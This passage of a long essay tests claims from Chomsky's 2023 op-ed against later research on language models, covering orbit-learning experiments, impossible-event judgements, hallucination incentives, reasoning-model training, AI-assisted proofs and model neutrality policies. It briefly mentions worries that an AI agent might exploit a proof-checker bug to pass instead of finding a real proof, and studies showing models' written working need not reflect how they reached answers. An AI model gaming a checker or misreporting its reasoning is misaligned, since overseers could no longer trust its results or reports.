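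The op-ed claims that these programs cannot say what could and could not be the case. As a claim about performance, this is *refuted*, since GPT-4 could answer more than nine in ten everyday counterfactual questions within weeks of the op-ed. How reliably the newest models reason about unfamiliar cases is *contested*. The high scores on CLADDER and the low scores on CounterBench are both hard to interpret, and none of these studies compares people with current reasoning models on the same new written questions.

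### Working out a law from data

The op-ed criticizes programs that predict the motion of bodies without using Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested almost exactly this case by training a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small on ten million simulated solar systems. Instead of words, the model received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data.

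A model could predict this well because it had learned either the law of gravity or the shapes of orbits. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues tested how the model generalised from a small amount of new data. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose correct outputs depended only on those quantities. They trained the model a little further on each one, then checked its outputs for other orbits.

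A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would give similar outputs for two orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. But this model often gave different outputs for very similar states. It also often gave similar outputs for very different states.

The team also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, it found

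F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which leaves out the distance altogether. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law.

This result favours the op-ed. The model could predict orbits very accurately but had not learned the law behind them, or even a single consistent wrong law.

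Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The model began training with no information about which bins were close together and never fully learned this, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. Inside the network, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud of points.

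Liu and colleagues made three changes. They entered the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors, and limited how many past positions it could use. When the model could use a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse to it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

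Chomsky's defenders can find support in this result, because the op-ed argues that a learner needs limits on what it can consider before it can explain anything, and this model found forces only after researchers had limited it. But the op-ed also says that programs of this kind are unlimited by design, and the limits here were simple changes to an ordinary transformer. The changes did not include a formula for gravity, though they did reflect some knowledge of the answer, since Liu and colleagues knew that in Newton's mechanics the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time steps are short. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier system that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

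The orbit experiment applies only partly to chatbots. It gives a good reason not to assume that a model of any size has found the law behind its accurate predictions. But the orbit model had received only coordinates, while a chatbot's training text includes Newton's law many times, and the chatbot can write a program that applies it. Unlike the orbit model, it can also propose a formula for a table of data, test it and try another.

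*CausalDS* (2026) is closer to that kind of work because it tests AI agents on causal questions in data analysis. GPT-6 came first in one of its rankings and fourth in another, while GPT-5.5 came 11th in both. That is fast progress between two generations of models, although estimating effects from data still falls short of discovering a law of nature.

The claim that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws" is *borne out* for a plain predictor like the one Vafa and colleagues trained. It is *contested* for machine learning as a whole, because the systems that recovered Newton's law or his forces had help from people who already knew the answer.

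### Prediction and "pseudoscience"

The op-ed calls successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience". Kepler is a good counterexample. As Vafa and colleagues recount, his ellipses predicted the paths of the planets with near-perfect precision, but he could not explain why the planets followed them. The ellipses gave Newton something exact to explain, and he later derived Kepler's laws from his own. They would have been valuable to astronomers even if he hadn't.

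A defender could answer that Kepler was also looking for a cause. He thought the sun drove the planets around with something like magnetism. But that explanation was wrong, and only the predictive part of his work lasted.

"Pseudoscience" is also an odd choice of word for authors who rely on Popper. He considered a theory unscientific if no observation could count against it, but a program's prediction of where a planet will be next week can easily turn out to be wrong. The narrower claim that prediction is not the whole of science would be easier to defend, and the orbit experiment illustrates it well.

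### Possible and impossible events

According to the op-ed, language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The op-ed applies this claim to languages and to the world in general, and quotes Sherlock Holmes on eliminating the impossible and accepting whatever remains, however improbable. Researchers have tested whether models can separate impossible events from improbable ones.

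*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models give to the two sentences in a pair. A model was right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability. The study's final version covers five models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test on 35 models, with some much harder pairs.

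| Sentence pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 93% to 98% | 100% |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 74% to 84% | 95% |
| "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" / "… by the brake" | 50% or less | No comparable score |

The human score was perfect partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate the ordinary sentences as clearly more plausible than ones like "The laptop bought the teacher". Even so, the models in their study had little difficulty with impossible events. They did worse on events that are merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny.

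The results differ because of the words in the sentences. "The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as its plausible counterpart, so vocabulary favors neither. In the parking-ticket pair, the impossible sentence uses "brake", which is related to cars, and the possible one uses "explorer", which isn't. Language models give higher probabilities to words that fit the topic, which favors the impossible sentence in this pair.

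Michaelov and colleagues tracked a family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The models improved on the easier pairs but never rose above chance on the hardest ones. If anything, the larger models got worse on the hardest pairs as training went on.

None of these models had the later training that turns a predictor into a chatbot. The researchers chose them to study what models predict, not how they answer questions. Asking a chatbot whether a brake can issue a parking ticket would be a different test. The probability of a sentence also depends on its topic and how common its words are, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise an impossible event, just as surprisal proved a poor measure of whether models recognise bad grammar.

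Even so, *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found that language models give different probabilities to impossible events and inconceivable ones. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, while baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable because it makes no sense. People sorted the two kinds consistently, although they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. A model that the study followed through training separated the inconceivable from the impossible before it separated the impossible from the improbable. Young children also have trouble with that second distinction, and often say that unlikely things can't happen.

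In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences describing, for example, a probable event and an impossible one, and recorded the models' internal activity at the final full stop of each sentence. They subtracted one recording from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result was a direction in the network's activity that separates probable events from impossible ones. They used such directions to sort new sentences.

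In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes far better. It also worked on pairs from the set that supplied the parking-ticket sentences, where the probabilities are misleading. In the examples below, Lepori and colleagues used both measures from Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to estimate how many people would call an event possible.

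| "Someone is about to …" | People who said "possible" | Estimate from internal activity | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal measure also came closer to people's answers across the full sets of sentences. There is some early evidence that the models use this information. When the researchers pushed a smaller Gemma model's activity towards "impossible" while it completed "Someone measured the furniture using a", its suggestions changed from tape measures and rulers to instruments such as telescopes and microscopes.

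Even newer models do not fully agree with people about how likely things are. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared reasoning models with people on 210 inferences about what was likely, and found that the models did not reproduce the spread of people's answers. A model can differ from people in this way and still recognise that cleaning a cloud is impossible.

Applied to events, the claim that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" is *refuted* on the performance reading. The parking-ticket sentences show that a model's predictions can fail to reflect the distinction, but the larger models represent it. On the in-principle reading, the claim is *contested*, because a defender can say that a pattern learned from text is not a judgement about what could happen.

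### The flat earth and factual errors

The op-ed complains that these programs can learn that the earth is flat just as they can learn that it is round. This is true of the first stage of training, in which a model has to predict what flat-earthers write as well as what astronomers write. It does so by making each prediction depend on the text that came before:

P("flat" | a flat-earth forum) > P("flat" | an astronomy textbook)

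Training on a false claim therefore makes a model more likely to repeat it, especially when the surrounding text resembles the claim's source. If nearly everything written on a subject repeats the same mistake, the model will probably repeat it too. Later training favours answers that people rate as correct, so a chatbot asked plainly about the shape of the earth will normally say it is round. It can still explain what flat-earthers believe, as a historian of science can.

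The op-ed's remark is *borne out* as a description of what these systems can learn. It doesn't support the conclusion that they can't distinguish the true claim from the false one, because a system has to distinguish the two kinds of text to predict both well.

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that chatbots would state falsehoods even if all their training text were true, because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can only guess. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

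Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and gets none by saying "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini answered almost all of a set of deliberately hard factual questions and got 75% wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of the questions and got 26% of the full set wrong. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. These 2025 figures are a poor guide to errors in everyday use, where most questions are easier. No single error rate could describe a chatbot, because the rate depends on the questions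 and on how readily the model declines to answer.

The op-ed predicted that such programs would either produce falsehoods along with truths or commit to nothing. There is a trade-off between the two, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and gave almost as many correct answers.

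## Reasoning models and new results in mathematics

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that true intelligence shows in thoughts that are "improbable but insightful", and that it also requires "creative criticism". Open problems in mathematics are a better test of such originality than already solved questions, whose answers may have been in the model's training text. Experts can judge how surprising a solution is, and a computer can check the proof.

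### How a reasoning model works

In 2022 researchers noticed that language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt included worked examples or just told the model to think step by step. This probably helps partly because a network does about the same amount of calculation for every piece of text it writes, so a model that writes out its working does more calculation before it answers. It can also use each intermediate result in the next step.

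Reasoning models write out their working without such a prompt. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 review of the science. Companies keep the details of their training secret, but a common published method has four steps:

1. Developers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation with a known solution or a program that has to pass certain tests.
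2. The model writes several attempts. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so.

Suppose three of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 3/8, so each right attempt scores A = 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 and each wrong one A = 0 − 3/8 = −3/8. The algorithm changes the network's numbers in the direction that raises

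A₁ log P(attempt 1) + … + A₈ log P(attempt 8)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole attempt. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

This version checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through muddled reasoning gets as much credit as one reached through clear reasoning.

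After training a model, developers can use more computation on a hard question by letting the model write for longer, collecting many attempts and keeping the best, or connecting it to software that tests its output.

### Programs "like ChatGPT"

The main argument for counting reasoning models among the op-ed's "programs like ChatGPT" is that they are built on the same next-word predictors. Like ChatGPT, they were also trained with rewards. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has criticized big claims about these models, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no extra magic" in them.

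Rewarding a model for answers that have been checked gives it a source of truth, at least in mathematics and programming, which people's rankings did not give ChatGPT. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that few people would have written, as long as it leads to right answers. The op-ed's phrase "lumbering statistical engine" is an even worse description of such a model than it was of ChatGPT.

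Some systems also include a proof checker, which applies fixed rules of logic that people wrote. A defender of Chomsky could reasonably say that the checker in these systems supplies the constraint he thinks machine learning lacks, but that argument doesn't cover a model working alone.

OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit-distance problem is a case of the second kind. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, though people improved on it within weeks. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model found the counterexample by reasoning, without a proof checker. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's working,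 so outsiders can't examine the original.

On balance, reasoning models still belong to the class the op-ed criticised. Chomsky and his co-authors attributed the faults they saw to the models' design, which training with a different reward does not change.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, while he was a doctoral student. It concerns puzzles called unique games. In one such puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cat each pick 0, 1 or 2, and counting up from 2 leads back to 0. Ben's number must be one more than Ann's, Cat's one more than Ben's, and Ann's one more than Cat's. The games are called unique because each rule links two people, and once one of them has picked, only one choice by the other satisfies the rule.

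A puzzle is easy if all its rules can hold at once. You can try a number for Ann, follow the rules around, and start again with another number if they clash. Here 0, 1 and 2 work. If we change the last rule so that Ann's number must be two more than Cat's, the best choice satisfies only two of the three rules. In a puzzle with thousands of people and a few such clashes, following the rules from person to person soon fails, because nobody knows which rules to give up.

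Khot's conjecture states how bad this gets. For any small fraction ε, there is some number of choices per person that makes it NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

- those where some set of choices satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules
- those where no set of choices satisfies more than ε of them.

With ε at 1%, the task is to distinguish puzzles that are 99% solvable from those that are at most 1% solvable. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning that have no known fast method.

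The conjecture matters because it implies that some standard algorithms are hard to improve on. One such algorithm divides a network into two groups, aiming for as many links as possible between them. It guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the same holds for many other optimization problems.

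OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, along with results on hundreds of other problems. The next day, Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, posted text messages about it from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

The proof's central device struck her most. Researchers in this area usually take a problem they know to be hard and turn it into a unique game, so that solving the game would solve the original problem. They encode each possible choice as a long string, so that a test can detect inconsistent choices by reading only a few places. The best-known encoding, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a choice. With ten options, that makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, answers.

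Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A noise test compares places in the code after small random changes. She said the construction was recursive and was neither the long code nor a later one called the short code. A program that could only repeat familiar arguments would have used one of those, so by her account the proof was improbable.

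She was less sure that it was insightful. She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece together two of the paper's key claims from passages scattered through the text. She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, but thought there was a lot to learn from "the aliens". The proof has a certificate in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to follow the argument to confirm that it is correct.

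Mathematicians had been working on similar ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Minzer and two doctoral students had already proved a weaker relative, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, in which one person's pick can leave the other with four acceptable choices. They posted their 95-page paper three days after he heard the rumours. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also relied on a new error-correcting code and followed seven years of work by Minzer on related problems. Experts therefore saw looking for a new code as a sensible plan, so the AI's approach was less alien than Moshkovitz's first reaction suggests. OpenAI's result was stronger, and it probably did not depend on the work of Minzer's team, since the rumours started before they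 published.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error for numbers up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. In its original form, the hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line.

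In August 2026, Anthropic described a smaller result that its model Claude had reached as a by-product of a failed attempt at the hypothesis. An AI proof that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line followed in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement about who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan, which was for him and Claude to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he found the setting in number theory where those ideas might work together. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials and have their own version of the hypothesis.

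Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, which derivatives can detect. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, so its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, standard operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would partly replace multiplicity.

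Claude proposed that the chain have √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there were tens of such moments. By the end, Claude had far outpaced him.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "genuinely amazing" but objected to reports that AI had done it alone. He thought current AI could not have managed without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He may well be right, and the best evidence about Claude's share is the account of someone who works for its maker. But the op-ed denied that programs could have insights, which is a different question from whether they could work unaided. If Alpöge's account is roughly right, the length of the chain was one.

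Lean settles whether the proof is correct. A mathematician, or a model, writes the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from axioms or from results already proved. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that Alpöge had released no ordinary paper, only the code, which ran to about 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after answering four questions:

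1. **Is the statement right?** Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one?** Two independent programs compared the two and found them identical.
4. **Is every step valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

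The number of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions past bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls worries that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had never seen an agent try this unless asked. He wrote one of the two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

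Sutherland at MIT (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran their own checks of the proof. It compiled in full and used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

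Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still takes 13 statements as given. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Nobody can yet say how much of either this proof contains. Experts have already worked through the October result, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

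AI also played a leading part that autumn in proofs that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, that computers with very little memory gain nothing from randomness, that two large n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) steps, and that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the VP versus VNP problem was long regarded as a warm-up for the famous P versus NP problem.

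### Right answers and reasoning

None of this shows directly how the models work. Marcus made that point in 2023 on a machine-learning email list, during an argument about the op-ed. When another researcher suggested that ChatGPT had patches of competence, Marcus asked whether a broken clock, which is correct twice a day, deserves credit for patches of understanding of time.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied with a question a former student had asked ChatGPT: how many legs does the rear left side of a cat have? ChatGPT said four. Hinton then asked a young man with a learning disability, who also said four. Nobody would conclude from this that the man understands nothing, so Hinton saw no reason to conclude it about ChatGPT. Marcus answered that correct behavior can have many causes, which is why psychologists study errors and unfamiliar cases. His example was Minerva,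 a model that could do two-digit arithmetic but failed at multiplying four-digit numbers.

Both men were right that a mistake doesn't show that a system never understands, and that a success doesn't show that it does. You can expose a broken clock by checking it at another time, and open problems test a model in a similar way. The model can't have memorised the answer, and it can't reach a long proof by luck, because Lean rejects a proof with even one bad step.

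Companies choose which successes to announce, so the failures matter too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the October release reported solutions or progress on 372. That is about 9%, but these were research problems, which a system that was right only by chance would not have solved.

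Someone can choose the right answer on a quiz for a bad reason, but a complete proof contains its reasons, and Lean has checked them. How the model found them is still an open question.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025, addressed that kind of question with puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reported that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that giving the models the solution method made no difference.

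Occasional slips don't explain such a sudden collapse. A model that made mistakes at a steady rate and completed 127 moves correctly 80% of the time would complete the 255 moves for eight discs about 64% of the time. In a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen blamed limits on how much the models could write and pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen is right about the puzzles, and the error is embarrassing for Apple's paper. The writing limits explain failures on very tall towers but not on eight discs, since 255 moves fit easily into a model's answer.

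Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, though he thought a machine with so much memory should do better. Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, later told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no new test results. The Riemann proof is better evidence, because it stays coherent over far more steps than any of Apple's puzzles required. But Claude had a proof checker available, so the proof is only weak evidence that a model can carry out a long procedure without tools.

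A separate line of research asks whether the written working is real. Quanta's review describes several experiments:

- Kambhampati's group replaced correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, and a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could serve in place of readable steps.
- A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps had very little effect on the answer.

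This is good evidence against treating a model's written working as a record of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that no reasoning took place. If a model can succeed with dots, it is doing useful calculation inside the network that the text doesn't reveal. Much of the research also used small models, and everyone Quanta interviewed accepted that the findings might not apply to the leading ones.

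Kambhampati's theory is that the models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the first. On this view, the extra text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. The model then assembles something that looks like reasoning, and in mathematics and programming a check can remove the failures. The proofs rule out the simplest version of this theory, in which the model finds a stored solution, but they don't rule out recombination. Alpöge's proof draws on Stepanov and on theta lifts, which were both well known. But human mathematicians also recombine known ideas, and it is hard to call the new code in the Unique Games proof retrieval without also calling most of their work retrieval.

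The theory predicts that the models should be much weaker where no program can check the answer. Research by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. She told Quanta that people can trust the models outside checkable fields only if the models get the right answers for the right reasons, a concern the proofs don't address.

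### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians need creative criticism to judge which of two approaches is worth a year's work, long before there is a result to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

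Guessing would give 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and this model was the best of several, so it is unclear whether it did better than chance. The task is also hard for people, who would disagree with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. These models came out in a year when AI was solving famous problems, so skill at proofs doesn't seem to produce this kind of judgement. TASTE is a small test in one young field, where the experts' own preferences may be wrong, but its results are what Kambhampati's theory would predict.

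Models do much better at criticism that people can check. Breitner writes that in 2026 models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Finding a flaw in a program that experts trusted is criticism in the ordinary sense, and it is sometimes creative. The op-ed's doubts hold up best for judgements about what is worth doing.

### "Superficial and dubious"

AlphaFold had already contradicted the forecast that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", if that means they will be unreliable. With the proofs, the forecast is *refuted* for language models too on the performance reading, so it can no longer be defended by saying that Chomsky and his co-authors had chatbots in mind. An unchecked AI proof can still be dubious. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day over a sign error, and corrected 14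 others. But as Aaronson pointed out, by 20 November nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

On the in-principle reading, where "superficial" means lacking an explanation, the forecast is still *not testable as stated*. Mathematicians have a standard that could make it testable, because they distinguish a proof that only establishes a result from one that shows why it is true. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The proof will be hard to call superficial if they then use those ideas to prove other results, but it will be a good example for Chomsky's defenders if nobody ever finds a usable idea in its 76,000 lines.

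## Moral reasoning

The op-ed counts moral thinking as part of true intelligence. Its main evidence that ChatGPT lacks this ability is a conversation Watumull had with it about Mars. He began by asking whether it would be moral to terraform the planet, or transform it so that people could live there. ChatGPT called the question complex and controversial, gave an argument on each side, and said the answer depended on how much one valued the planet's natural state. When he asked for its own perspective, it replied that as an AI it had none, then gave more arguments.

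Watumull next asked why an AI couldn't have a perspective, and whether people could morally ask an amoral AI for help with moral decisions. ChatGPT answered the first question by saying it had no experiences or feelings, and the second with another summary of both sides. Finally, he asked whether its moral indifference was immoral. It replied that it had no moral beliefs and so could be neither moral nor immoral, and that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for aligning it with their principles.

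Chomsky and colleagues see "something like the banality of evil" in ChatGPT's answers. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt coined "the banality of evil" to describe Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to death camps and said at his trial that he had followed orders. In their view, ChatGPT recites the standard arguments, won't take a stand, pleads a lack of intelligence and, like Eichmann, shifts responsibility to others, in this case its makers.

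The comparison with Eichmann doesn't fit well. Arendt blamed him for not thinking about what he was doing, which assumes that he could have. According to the op-ed, ChatGPT can't think morally at all, and if so, its makers really are responsible. ChatGPT's remarks about itself are also poor evidence. If its answers are "super-autocomplete", as the op-ed puts it, then so is its statement that it has no moral beliefs.

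The op-ed omitted a better criticism, which is that ChatGPT should have asked whether Mars has any life to protect, since the answer makes a large difference to the moral question. One of ChatGPT's arguments for leaving Mars alone was that "the universe's ecosystems" had existed for millions of years and deserved protection, but nobody has found an ecosystem on Mars or anywhere else beyond the earth.

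### Inability or policy

ChatGPT might have avoided taking a side because it couldn't reason about the question, or because OpenAI had trained it not to take sides. The op-ed gives both explanations when it says that ChatGPT's programmers restricted it "in the absence of a capacity to reason from moral principles". But if they restricted what it could say on controversial subjects, a conversation on such a subject mainly shows the effect of the restriction and can't show what ChatGPT could have done without it.

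Developers can produce this kind of neutrality with ranked answers like those OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In the usual version of the method, the model that scores answers learns scores s that fit the formula

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If people prefer a two-sided answer about abortion to a committed one 88% of the time, the scoring model learns to score the two-sided answer about 2 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88. Training the chatbot to get high scores then makes two-sided answers more probable. After many such comparisons, the chatbot also tends to give two-sided answers to similar questions, including ones that the people ranking answers may never have seen, such as those about terraforming Mars.

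Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published policy for its models, the model was supposed to represent significant viewpoints fairly and remain neutral by default, even on matters some people consider morally wrong. In one of the recommended answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model starts by saying that it has no opinions on the subject, much as ChatGPT told Watumull. But the policy also required plain answers where there is no real moral dispute. For example, the model was supposed to answer yes when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

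Developers who build on OpenAI's models could also change the default. In another of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the correct reply to the same question becomes a firm no with a reason. A model that can reply this way can argue for a position, and is usually silent because of its default setting. This doesn't show that the model holds the position, since a different instruction would produce the opposite answer.

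OpenAI's rules have changed over time. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a stronger commitment to "intellectual freedom" and fewer arbitrary restrictions. By October, the rules treated refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself. Under the October 2026 version, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Watumull's second question would probably count as asking the model to take a side.

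Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. The two documents are closer on contested political and moral questions than this contrast suggests. Under the constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information and, by default, not volunteer opinions on the most divisive subjects. It may still acknowledge having a view while declining to share it, and it should avoid being deliberately vague.

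Whether neutrality is a moral failing is itself a moral question, and OpenAI defends neutrality in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It says that if OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". More than a billion people use AI, so a chatbot that argued for one side on abortion or taxes could have more influence than any newspaper. Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that controversial discussions are the important ones, and that a participant who never commits to anything contributes little to them. Both points seem right, and a chatbot that argues well when asked but doesn't volunteer its opinions partly addresses both.

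Asking a new model Watumull's questions would therefore mostly test its developer's current policy. A more useful test would have the model defend one answer and then respond to changed facts. If it has argued that people may terraform a dead planet, it should reconsider when told that Mars has microbes, but not when told that the planet has a different name.

### The quality of moral arguments

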